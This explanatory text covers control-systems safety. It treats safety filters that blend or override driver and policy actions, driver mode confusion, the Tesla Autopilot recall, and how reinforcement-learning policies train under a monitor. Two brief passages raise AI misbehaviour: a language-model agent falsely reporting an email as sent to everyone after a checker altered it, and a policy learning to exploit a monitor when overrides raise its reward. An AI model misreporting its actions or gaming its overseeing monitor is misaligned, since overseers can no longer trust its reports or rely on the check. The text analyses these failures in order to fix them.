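Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a filter for racing drivers that intervenes early and by small amounts. The safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. The filter uses two learned estimates. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if the best possible driver takes over in state $x$. $Q(x, u)$ is the same quantity if the car first carries out action $u$. The filter looks for the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

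$$Q(x, u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.7 in the study. If $V$ is 2 meters, the next action must leave an achievable margin of at least 1.4. An action that leaves 1.6 goes through unchanged, and the filter corrects one that leaves only 1.

The gradual filter was compared with a *last-resort filter*, which does nothing until $V$ falls to zero and then hands full control to the fallback. The gradual filter acts sooner, but its limit, applied 30 times a second, still lets the margin shrink from 2 meters to about 6 centimeters in a third of a second.

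The filter tests 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback's. Each point is a blend of the two, and the filter executes the one that passes the test with the smallest fallback weight. Because the filter tests the blend itself, it can reject one that heads for an obstacle. But each blend shifts steering, throttle and brake toward the fallback in the same proportion, so if the two actions differ in all three, the filter changes all three, even when braking alone would be enough. Oh and colleagues also tried searching the whole range of actions, which could have found smaller corrections but was less safe because of errors in the learned estimates.

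In a test of the filter, 83 people drove on a simulated Silverstone circuit. Each person drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with the gradual filter, the last-resort filter or no filter, and then alone for another five minutes. Arrows on the screen showed any corrections to the steering and the pedals separately.

Drivers with the gradual filter almost never left the track or hit another car, and had significantly fewer failures than drivers without a filter. They also had fewer failures than the last-resort group, but that difference could be due to chance. The gradual filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% versus 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's inputs was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305, on controls that run from −1 to 1). Drivers felt more in control with it than with the last-resort filter, and rated the drive as smoother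 and more satisfying.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the gradual filter doesn't reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker, because drivers without a filter gave the highest average rating, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25 and 29 people.

In the last session, without any filter, both assisted groups drove slower laps than they had with help, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as those in the steering experiment.

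The gradual filter in the study differed from the last-resort filter in two ways. It intervened earlier, and it took account of what the driver was doing. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 would keep the second difference and remove most of the first, but no human drivers tried that version.

### Gradual intervention with learned policies

Oh and colleagues also tested other values of $\gamma$ with a learned racing policy driving. Raising $\gamma$, which triggers intervention earlier, made the ride smoother but increased the average change to the policy's actions, so earlier intervention isn't always less intrusive.

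In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide a similar adjustable setting for a robot hand that turns and moves objects with its fingers. Their filter adds a learned correction to the policy's action, and engineers can adjust how cautious it is with a single weight. When the policy received the object's position from motion-capture cameras, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of target positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the 4,800 trials were divided equally among the four combinations of policy and filter, there were 12 fewer drops and about 44 more missed targets. That trade-off makes sense for fragile objects such as the wineglass used in the test, but not for durable ones such as the rubber duck.

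Cao and colleagues built blending into the policy itself, an approach they call smooth policy composition. The executed action is a linear blend of the learned action and the fallback's, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the fallback. The weight depends on a safety margin $d$, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-d)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

The *sharpness* $p$ determines how late the fallback comes in. In the experiments it could range from 1 to 25. At $p = 1$, the fallback has a weight of 0.38 when half the margin is left and 0.85 when a tenth is left. At $p = 25$, its weight is practically zero at half the margin and 0.08 at a tenth. At the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 for every $p$, so the fallback has full control.

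Blending also reduces the random variation that a policy uses to explore during training. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the executed action has a quarter of the variance of the policy's proposed action, so the machine explores less as it gets closer to danger.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with an abrupt Simplex switch that used the same fallback. These are averages over five training runs, with violations counted during training:

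| Task | Return, abrupt | Violations, abrupt | Return, smooth | Violations, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a drone to a target | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Walking on uneven ground | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

On the drone task, the policy with the abrupt switch learned almost nothing. Cao and colleagues attribute this to frequent sudden interventions that made its training unstable. The methods' results were much closer on the other tasks, and the abrupt switch did slightly better at regulating glucose.

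For the drone and the walking robot, these figures come from a monitor that handed over control fully when half the safety margin remained. With a threshold of three quarters, neither method had any violations, so their performance can be compared more fairly. The smooth method was still far ahead on the drone (694 against 23), but the abrupt switch did better at walking (1,969 against 1,479), so the advantage of blending depends on the task.

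Smooth blending alone did not ensure safety. The comparison included AdaLam, which also blends a learned action with a safe one but trains the blending weight only to improve performance. It had no violations in the glucose task but averaged about 47,000 in the drone task.

Smooth policy composition also trains part of its own monitor, because the policy's reward influences $p$. When Cao and colleagues moved the cart's target away from the position that the fallback preferred, training settled on a larger $p$, and the fallback began to act later. Engineers therefore can't verify that part of the monitor just once, although the full takeover at the boundary stays fixed. In three runs with a real cart and pole, the method learned without leaving the safe range.

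### What happens to the safety certificate

As with partial overrides, a certificate for the fallback doesn't cover a blend, even one that gives the fallback a weight of 0.9.

Smooth policy composition can still guarantee safety because the fallback takes full control at the boundary. A Simplex switch allows any action from the policy while the fallback can still recover, so the same safety argument covers blended actions. The takeover threshold only has to leave enough room that the machine can't leave the safe set in a single step before the fallback takes over.

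A threshold of zero leaves no such room, and the smooth method averaged one violation on the drone and one on the walking robot. The certificate also relied on a simplified linear model of each machine. That may be why the abrupt switch had 50 violations with the drone, even though it handed over control with half the margin left.

The argument fails if the monitor checks proposed actions instead of states and then blends those actions. In the obstacle example, each controller's path clears the required distance by 0.3 meters, but the equal blend falls short by 1.2 meters. To derive the general shape of their weight formula, Cao and colleagues assume that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. Under that assumption, the blend would also clear the distance by 0.3 meters. Their guarantee at the boundary doesn't need this assumption, but a monitor that checked only the two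 original actions would need it.

The human-centered filter checks the blend after making it. If $V$ is zero or positive, the fallback's action passes, because it achieves $Q = V$, which is at least $\gamma V$. The filter therefore always has an allowed action, and $V$ can't become negative. This proof requires exact values of $V$ and $Q$. Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them and did not verify the approximations, so the evidence that their filter is safe is its record in the simulator.

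A control barrier function can make blending safe in another way. For many machines, its condition sets a linear limit on the controls, so any blend of two allowed controls is also allowed. But if the two controllers disagree about which way to pass the obstacle, their sideways commands cancel out, and the barrier function slows the car until it stops safely in front of the obstacle.

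## Mode confusion in drivers and its counterpart in policies

A person who shares control with a machine can develop *mode confusion*, a wrong belief about which functions are currently automated or what the automation will do. Researchers first studied it in aviation. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined how airline pilots lose track of their automation's modes. An autopilot has separate modes for climbing, cruising and approaching a runway, and it can change modes when conditions change. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is still holding altitude may not notice a descent in time. The Interflug crew near Moscow, who resisted their autopilot apparently without realizing it, had a similar problem.

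Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO trace mode confusion in cars to three causes in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025). Drivers can misread what the car is doing, for example by thinking cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is only losing speed on a hill. They can also be wrong about what a system can do, for example by believing automatic braking detects animals when it detects only vehicles. Or they can misjudge the danger, for example by looking away from the road because the car seems to be steering well.

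In one of several Tesla Model S road studies that van der Ploeg and colleagues review, some drivers believed the car was controlling both steering and speed when it was controlling only the speed, or neither. They usually discovered the mistake when the car did something unexpected or the researchers in the car pointed it out, and seldom from the display. One man realized it only when he noticed that he was steering the car himself, and then saw that the blue icon was missing from the dashboard.

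Mode confusion is hard to measure. A driver who is slow to take over may be confused about the mode, but may also be tired or distracted. Questionnaires measure drivers' beliefs more directly, but people can misunderstand the questions.

### More functions, more modes

Partial overrides add modes because one function can change while the others stay the same. A system that switches on and off as a whole has two modes. If steering and speed control switch separately, it has four. If each function can also be suspended while the driver acts and then resume, it has nine.

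Some combinations of assistance features never occur. For example, Tesla's lane-centering feature never runs without its cruise control, according to the *Autosteer* page of the Model 3 manual. Even so, a modern car can have many modes. The BMW 740d that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested has eight, from one with no assistance to one in which the car drives itself in slow motorway traffic.

The effect of an override also depends on which control the driver uses. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares four Level 2 systems for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers. The table shows how the systems responded to drivers during the study, in 2023 and 2024.

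| Driver's action | Ford BlueCruise and Nissan ProPILOT Assist | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | Support pauses and returns on release | Support pauses and returns on release | Support pauses and returns on release |
| Presses the brake | Support stops until the driver restarts it | Support stops until the driver restarts it | Support stops until the driver restarts it |
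| Steers within the lane | Lane centering stays on | Lane centering stops, but can return once the car is centered and the driver stops steering | Lane centering stops until the driver restarts it |

Overrides that end when the driver lets go are easier to keep track of. A driver who presses the accelerator and releases it gets the same support as before. After pressing the brake, the driver has to remember or check the display to know that the car is no longer steering. In the Ford and Nissan systems, a steering override also ended when the driver stopped steering, but in a Tesla it changed the mode until the driver changed it back.

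Even a brief override can have effects the driver doesn't expect. When a Model 3 can't detect the speed limit, it restricts its speed, and the driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator. Tesla warns that while the driver is pressing the pedal, the car will not brake for obstacles it detects. A driver who wants only a little more speed therefore also gives up automatic slowing for obstacles.

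### What owners know about their cars

Some drivers don't know which functions their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. A Consumer Reports catalogue lists adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard equipment on every model included, so owners who reported not having one of these features were probably wrong. Of the owners surveyed, 17.1% reported not having adaptive cruise control and 29.4% reported not having lane keeping assistance.

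About 77% of the owners were very or fully confident in their answer about lane keeping assistance, compared with 73% for cruise control, even though they were wrong about lane keeping assistance more often. The predicted share who knew they had lane keeping assistance rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

Unsure owners who gave wrong answers were especially likely to say they had never tried the feature or had received no information about it. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that dealers and in-car displays should guide drivers through a first use. That may help, but the survey doesn't show that trying a feature makes people aware of it, since people who don't know their car has a feature are also unlikely to try it.

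The researchers didn't check which features each car had, and manufacturers use different names for the same feature, so some of the apparent mistakes may not be real. The survey also couldn't detect the opposite and possibly more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature the car doesn't have.

The IIHS survey tested more detailed knowledge among regular users of the systems. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners, about 315 for each of the four systems. To take part, people had to find the symbols for the set speed, a vehicle ahead and active lane centering on a picture of the dashboard. Nearly 1,500 people failed this test, so the owners who remained probably understood their displays better than most.

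The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of a lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. In all four groups, most owners thought lane centering would stay on, which was correct for Ford and Nissan but wrong for Tesla and GM. Few Tesla owners knew that theirs would switch off.

Owners were also confused about whether they had to hold the wheel, and their beliefs had little to do with how their systems worked. The Ford and GM systems allow hands-free driving on certain roads, while the Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey required hands on the wheel. Yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought their system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, compared with 47% of Ford owners and 34% of GM owners.

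### Whether the design affects what drivers do

The owners then watched three highway scenes filmed from a car like their own, with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the line between the lanes. In the third, the truck and trailer first weaved in and out of their lane. Mueller and colleagues asked the owners whether they would steer to one side of their lane and how many hands they would have on the wheel. These are some of the answers:

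| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane centering stays on while the driver steers** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Would steer to one side, clear road** | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| **Would steer to one side, weaving truck** | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| **Would have no hands on the wheel, weaving truck** | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| **Would steer to one side on a clear road with the automation off** | 16% | 19% | 27% | 29% |

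After adjusting for what people said they would do without automation, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of systems that stay on were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, 26% more likely when passing the steady truck, and 29% more likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 40% less likely to say they would drive with no hands on the wheel when passing the steady truck, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in how likely they were to say they would drive with no hands on the wheel.

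The differences in hands-free driving are smaller than they first appear. With the weaving truck, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Much of that gap comes from Nissan, since Ford owners (7%) were close to Tesla owners (9%).

The brands may also attract different drivers. Ford and Nissan owners were more likely than Tesla and GM owners to steer to one side on a clear road even when they imagined driving with the automation off, which the design of the automation can't easily explain. With the automation on, their unadjusted rate of steering on the clear road was about 63% higher, and the adjustment reduced this to 36%. Other differences between the owners may explain some of the remaining gap. With only two brands for each design, the survey can't fully separate the effects of design and brand.

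People also reported only what they intended to do, while watching a video at home. A driver who intends to take the wheel may be looking at a phone when the truck starts to weave. The survey is therefore modest evidence that keeping the system on encourages drivers to take part.

### Should steering switch the system off?

The argument for switching lane centering off whenever the driver steers is that it makes clear who is steering. Mueller and colleagues explain that a driver who thinks lane centering is off may be surprised when it moves the wheel. If it always switches off, this can't happen until the driver or the system switches it on again.

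The argument against switching the system off when a driver steers is that drivers may then avoid steering. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests this as one explanation of the survey results, because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Similarly, in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes that Tesla's Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched off its own steering, which can discourage drivers from getting involved. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

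The survey weakens the case for switching off. That design can prevent confusion only if drivers know about it, and most Tesla and GM owners thought their systems stayed on. If the systems had stayed on, those owners would have been right.

However, some systems that stay on push back so hard that drivers complain about the car fighting them, according to Mueller and colleagues. One remedy is to make the resistance fade quickly as the driver continues to turn the wheel. In effect, the car first blends its own command with the driver's and then follows the driver's, as in haptic shared control.

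Switching off can mean that the car stops all its support at once, or that it stops steering but continues to control the speed. The second is a partial override by the driver, and Tesla's crash records show how it can go wrong.

### The Tesla recall

Autopilot combined two features, Autosteer for steering and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control for speed. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on. A driver could do this by accident, and the car would then hold its speed with nobody steering.

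If such a car is traveling at 30 meters per second and points 1 degree away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at about half a meter per second. If it starts 0.85 meters from the lane line, it begins to leave the lane after 1.6 seconds. Its speed hasn't changed, so the driver doesn't feel it slow down.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, from 2018 to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer without meaning to or without noticing, while cruise control stayed on. The agency studied 55 of these in detail and found that 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. None of the 111 was fatal, compared with 13 of the 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a person or object in its path.

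These counts don't show how often the problem occurs per mile, because NHTSA found that Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Investigators also had to infer from the data that a driver had not noticed the change. The agency attributed the crashes to driver inattention combined with the system's design, and a driver watching the road would probably have seen the car drift.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that may not be enough to prevent misuse. One of the risks it lists is that drivers may "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but issued the recall to resolve the investigation.

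The remedy was a software update that, among other changes, enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the part that dealt with mode confusion. Tesla added a setting that lets drivers start Autosteer and cruise control together with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, turning the wheel switches off both features. The car then slows noticeably, which alerts the driver that it is no longer steering.

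The setting turns a partial override into a full one, much as Airbus's modification did when it disconnected the autopilot. It also reduces the number of modes. The older setting let a driver have both features on, only cruise control on, or neither. According to Tesla, drivers can't use cruise control by itself with the new one, so only two modes remain. The drawback is that the car slows down when the driver may only have wanted to move over within the lane, and a vehicle close behind may have to brake.

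Tesla left the new setting off by default in cars that received the update. Drivers could easily turn it on or off, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. In April 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists mode confusion as one of the problems to examine.

By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. NHTSA classified five of them as accidental steering overrides in which cruise control stayed on. The new setting is supposed to switch off cruise control in that situation, so the setting was presumably off in those five cars. Accidental overrides made up 24% of the crashes in the agency's three main categories before the recall and 25% afterward. These figures show no improvement, but 20 crashes are too few to rule one out.

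NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, had been remedied by the end of 2025. That figure counts cars with the new software but doesn't measure how many drivers use the new setting. The agency asked Tesla for weekly numbers on that use. Tesla requested confidentiality for its whole first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) states that no public version is available.

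### The car that ignored its accelerator

A car can also confuse its driver by rejecting a partial override. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found an example when they tested the BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. They used the owner's manual to diagram the car's modes and the signals between car and driver at each mode change. They then looked for steps where the car or the driver could miss or misread a signal, and tested some of these steps on the road.

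In one test, a driver used Personal Pilot, which drives the car in motorway queues at up to 60 kilometers per hour and lets the driver do other things. A few seconds after the system came on, the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the steering wheel only lightly. The car did not respond until the driver gripped the wheel.

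The driver had tried to take over the speed and leave the steering to the car, which was reasonable because the car was well placed in its lane and the gap ahead was growing. But in this mode the accelerator has no effect unless the driver is holding the wheel. This rule follows a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It prevents the driver from switching the system off with the pedal alone, which might leave the car moving with nobody steering, as happened with the Teslas.

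van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to the pedal with a spoken or audible warning that the driver must also hold the wheel. This would keep the rule and remove the confusion. The incident happened to one driver in unusual conditions, and other drivers in the same tests took hold of the wheel without difficulty because they had no urgent need to speed up. It shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

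Reading the manual was not enough to prevent mistakes either. The researchers had expected from the manual that another mode, which allows supervised hands-free driving, would start automatically when conditions were right. On the road, it started only after the driver let go of the wheel.

### When a policy's estimate is wrong

The counterpart of mode confusion in a policy is a wrong estimate of the state, caused by treating the proposed action as the executed one. Many control programs estimate a car's state by predicting the effect of the last command and then correcting the prediction with sensor readings. For the car's speed, a simple version is

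$$\hat{v}_{t+1} = (1 - K)(\hat{v}_t + a_t\,\Delta t) + K z_{t+1}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the estimated speed, $a_t$ is the proposed acceleration, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $z$ is the sensor's reading. The weight $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the sensor.

If the monitor executes $u$ instead of $a$ for many steps, and the sensor is accurate, the error settles at

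$$\hat{v} - v = \frac{1 - K}{K}\,(a - u)\,\Delta t$$

Suppose the system runs at ten steps per second, and the policy proposes a steady speed while the monitor brakes at 4 meters per second squared. If $K$ is 0.1, the speed estimate ends up 3.6 meters per second too high. A policy that uses it to time a turn 2 seconds ahead would overestimate how far the car will travel by about 7 meters. If $K$ is 0.5, the error is 0.4 meters per second. Using $u$ in the formula instead of $a$ removes the error for any $K$.

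The problem is therefore small for anything the car can measure accurately and often, such as wheel speed. It is larger for things that software must infer from the car's response, such as the grip of the road or the strength of the brakes. Suppose a policy requests braking of 2 meters per second squared and the monitor brakes at 6. A program that compares the request with the result will estimate that the brakes are three times as strong as expected. If braking of 3 is needed after the monitor stops intervening, the policy will request only 1. From 10 meters per second, the car would then take 50 meters to stop instead of about 17, unless the program corrects its estimate in time.

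In that example, the override still affects the policy after it ends. A driver can make the same kind of mistake after braking by forgetting that lane centering is still off.

Partial overrides can make such errors harder to detect. After a full takeover, none of the policy's commands match the car's movements, and engineers can reset the estimates before the policy resumes control. In a partial override, the car may still follow the policy's steering commands exactly, so a program that checks only steering would detect no problem. Similarly, drivers could not tell from the Tesla's steady speed that it had stopped steering.

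### Reporting the override

One remedy is to give the policy, at each step, the action that the machine executed and an *override flag*, which shows whether the monitor intervened. For partial overrides, the flag should be the whole mask, because a single yes or no would not show whether the policy still controls the steering.

The car's movement depends only on the executed action, so that action is enough to correct the estimate of the state. The flag helps predict what the monitor will do next, which matters when the monitor has a latch. Two cars might be traveling at 15 meters per second on identical stretches of clear road. In one, the monitor triggered a second ago and will keep braking until the car stops, while in the other it is inactive. The policy can safely pull into a gap in faster traffic only in the second car. Without a flag or some other record of the latch, the policy may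 receive identical observations in both.

If the monitor has no latch or other memory, its decision depends only on the current state and the proposed action. A policy that knows the state then doesn't need the flag, because the same proposal in the same state always leads to the same result.

The flag that reports an override always reaches the policy one step late, because the monitor can judge an action only after the policy has proposed it. At ten steps per second, a car traveling at 20 meters per second covers 2 meters before the policy can respond. During that time, the car may execute an inconsistent combined action, which the flag cannot prevent.

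The policy must also learn to use the information. If the monitor never intervened during training, the flag was always zero, so a value of one is out of distribution. The network may ignore it or respond unpredictably. A signal alone isn't enough for human drivers either. According to Tesla, a chime sounds and an icon changes or disappears when Autosteer switches off, but drivers can miss both. The optional setting adds a change in speed, which is harder to miss and reduces the danger.

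### Making the policy insensitive to the override

The other remedy is to remove the inputs that an override changes, as PACS did by leaving velocity out of the policy's observations. The policy then needs neither a flag nor training with the monitor. This works well when the right movement depends mainly on position, as it often does for a slow robot arm.

A driving policy usually needs the car's speed as an input. Suppose two cars are 30 meters from a stop line, one traveling at 10 meters per second and the other at 20. The first must brake at about 1.7 meters per second squared to stop at the line, and the second at about 6.7. A policy that receives only the position gives both cars the same command, so at least one of them will stop in the wrong place.

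Removing inputs also works for only some overrides. Overriding the steering changes the car's position, and engineers can't hide that from a policy that has to stay in a lane. They have to report the change to the policy or train it to recover.

Engineers can combine the two remedies by sending the executed action to the program that estimates the state and giving the policy only the corrected estimate. The policy then receives an accurate speed and doesn't need an input showing whether the policy or the monitor set it. If the monitor has a latch, though, the policy still needs the flag.

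A similar problem can arise when a language model works as an *agent*, a program that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Each call contains several fields, and a checker that edits only some of them performs a partial override. Suppose an agent addresses an email about a canceled meeting to the whole company, and a checker changes the address to that of a single manager before sending it. If the tool returns only "sent", the agent's record still contains the original address. The agent will then proceed as if everyone had been informed, and it may give the user a false report.

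The same two remedies apply. The tool could return the fields it used, along with a note that the checker changed the address. Or the agent could look up the sent email before doing anything that depends on it, which takes an extra step but works even if the checker leaves no note.

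## What a policy learns from actions it did not choose

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using records of what it did and what happened next. When a monitor changes an action during training, engineers must decide whether to record the original action or the changed one. This choice affects what the policy learns about each component of the action, and how well it copes if the monitor later stops intervening.

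### Which action to record

Suppose the policy proposes (1, 2), which means steering slightly left and speeding up. The monitor changes the acceleration from 2 to −4, so the car executes (1, −4), and the reward for the step is 5. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record a step like this. The table applies them to this example, with a penalty of 2 for needing a correction.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
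|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Executed action | (1, −4) | 5 |
| Both | (1, 2) and (1, −4) | 3 and 5 |

*On-policy* methods learn only from actions the current policy has just sampled. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and the calculation assumes that the policy chose that action. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect these methods to work better when they learn from the action the policy proposed than from the monitor's replacement. The monitor is then part of the environment, and the policy learns that proposing 2 in this state leads to braking.

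*Off-policy* methods can also learn from actions that another driver or an older policy chose. They are better trained on the executed action, (1, −4), because that action and its reward correctly record what braking does in this state.

Recording the executed action can badly mislead an on-policy method. Suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor replaces the draw with −4. Because −4 is six standard deviations from the mean, recording it shifts the curve about six times as strongly as a typical draw would. The curve moves toward −4 if the step went better than expected and away from it if the step went worse, even though the policy's own acceleration had no effect on the result.

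Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained policies to balance a pendulum under a monitor that could override their actions. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method, recording the proposed action for training gave an average return of 988 out of 1,000. Recording the executed action gave 851 with the monitor on and 307 with it off. With soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, recording the executed action gave about 985 with the monitor on or off.

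Most published methods record the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues list 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods that use one of the first three records in the table. Five of these, including the projection method of Gros and colleagues, store only the proposed action. Six store it with a penalty, and two store the executed action.

The choice of how to treat a rejected action dates back to early work on shields. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the policy learns from the executed action and can also learn from the rejected one, either by receiving a penalty for it or by crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. The paper concludes that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and without one, the policy has no reason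 to avoid them.

Penalties can also hinder learning. In one of their grid-world tests, the only version that found the best route had no penalty and let the policy submit a ranked list of three actions, so that it could learn about several at once. In the later experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, however, a penalty improved training.

### Why a replaced component stays untrained

If a monitor replaces a component in some state whatever value the policy proposes, on-policy training can't teach the policy what to propose there. Suppose the policy draws each component independently from its own bell curve, and training records the proposed action. To decide how to move the center $\mu_i$ of component $i$'s curve, a basic on-policy method calculates

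$$g_i = G\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{\partial \mu_i}$$

where $G$ is the return that followed and $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability density of the proposed value $a_i$ in state $s$. The average of $g_i$ over many draws is the *gradient*, the rate at which the expected return rises as $\mu_i$ increases. For a component that the monitor always replaces, the average is zero:

1. The machine executes the fallback's value $f_i$ and never $a_i$, so $a_i$ has no effect on the return. The other components do affect it, but the policy draws them independently of $a_i$.
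2. Since $G$ and $a_i$ are independent, the average of their product splits into two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \mathbb{E}[G]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{\partial \mu_i}\right]$$

3. The second average is zero, because the total probability is 1 wherever the center lies:

$$\int \pi_i\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial \mu_i}\,da_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_i}\int \pi_i\,da_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_i}\,1 = 0$$

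Individual estimates are still nonzero. Their variance is $\mathbb{E}[G^2]/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the curve, so training keeps moving the center in random directions.

Suppose the return averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and $\sigma_i$ is 1. A single estimate then has a standard deviation of about 10.2. Most methods subtract the average return first, which reduces this to 2, and averaging 100 samples reduces it further to 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the center of the policy's acceleration drifts randomly from its starting value by about 0.2 over 10,000 updates, or by about 1 if the method doesn't subtract the average return.

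In practice, one neural network usually produces every component of the action in every state, so training it on steering, or on states where the monitor is inactive, also changes the acceleration outputs that were not trained directly. Those outputs may happen to be sensible, but a monitor intervenes most reliably in dangerous states, where an untrained output is least acceptable.

Off-policy methods have the same problem in a different form. If the records contain proposed actions, the true value of an action doesn't depend on the replaced component, but the critic's estimate will have small accidental slopes. The policy follows those slopes, and if one persists, the policy moves steadily in one direction instead of wandering. If the records contain executed actions, the critic has data only for an acceleration of −4 in these states and has to extrapolate the value of any other.

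SAC also rewards a policy for acting randomly, to encourage exploration. When the monitor replaces a component of the action, randomness in that component does not lower the task reward, so training spreads the policy's values for it over the whole available range. If that range runs from −8 to 3 meters per second squared and every value is equally likely, 27% of the policy's outputs are commands to speed up.

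The derivation doesn't cover a policy whose components depend on each other. If the policy chooses its acceleration first and then picks the steering to match, the proposed acceleration affects the return through the executed steering. Training then adjusts the proposed acceleration, but only to improve the choice of steering.

When the monitor takes full control in a state, the policy doesn't learn any component of the action there. When the monitor overrides only the braking, the policy's steering still improves and the return rises, which can hide that the policy isn't learning to brake.

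The policy's steering also adapts to the monitor's braking. Suppose the monitor always slows the car to 5 meters per second before a corner with a radius of 10 meters. The policy practices the corner many times, but only at that speed, where following it requires a sideways acceleration of 2.5 meters per second squared. If the monitor stops intervening and the policy's untrained acceleration brings the car in at 10 meters per second, the same path requires 10 meters per second squared, more than the 7.85 that the tires in the friction example can supply.

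### When the override depends on the proposal

Most monitors intervene only if the proposed value is unsafe, so the policy can affect how often they act. Suppose the monitor replaces any acceleration above a limit $c$. To keep the calculation simple, let the return be $G_0$ whenever the proposal stands and $G_1$ whenever the monitor replaces it. The gradient is then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \frac{G_1 - G_0}{\sigma}\; n\!\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

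where $J$ is the expected return and $n$ is the height of the standard bell curve. If an override lowers the return, training moves the proposals back below the limit. If it raises the return, training moves them further above it, which gives the policy an incentive to exploit the monitor.

The gradient shrinks quickly as the center moves past the limit. With $G_0 = 8$, $G_1 = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is −1.2 when the center is at the limit and −0.013 when the center is 3 above it. If other traffic varies the return by a standard deviation of 2, the signal matches the noise after about five samples in the first case and more than 22,000 in the second. A policy that starts by proposing very unsafe values may therefore never learn to stop proposing them.

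A fixed penalty for each override lowers $G_1$, which strengthens the signal near the limit but hardly helps far beyond it. If the monitor always replaces the component, a fixed penalty doesn't help at all, because the penalty is the same whatever the policy proposes.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction works in both cases. If the policy loses $\alpha(a_i - f_i)^2$ whenever the monitor replaces $a_i$ with $f_i$, and the monitor always does so, the penalty adds $-2\alpha(\mu_i - f_i)$ to the gradient. This term is −1.2 when $\alpha = 0.1$, the center $\mu_i$ is 2 and the fallback value $f_i$ is −4, and it grows in magnitude as the center moves further from the fallback value. The policy therefore learns to propose the monitor's fallback value. Components that the monitor keeps incur no penalty.

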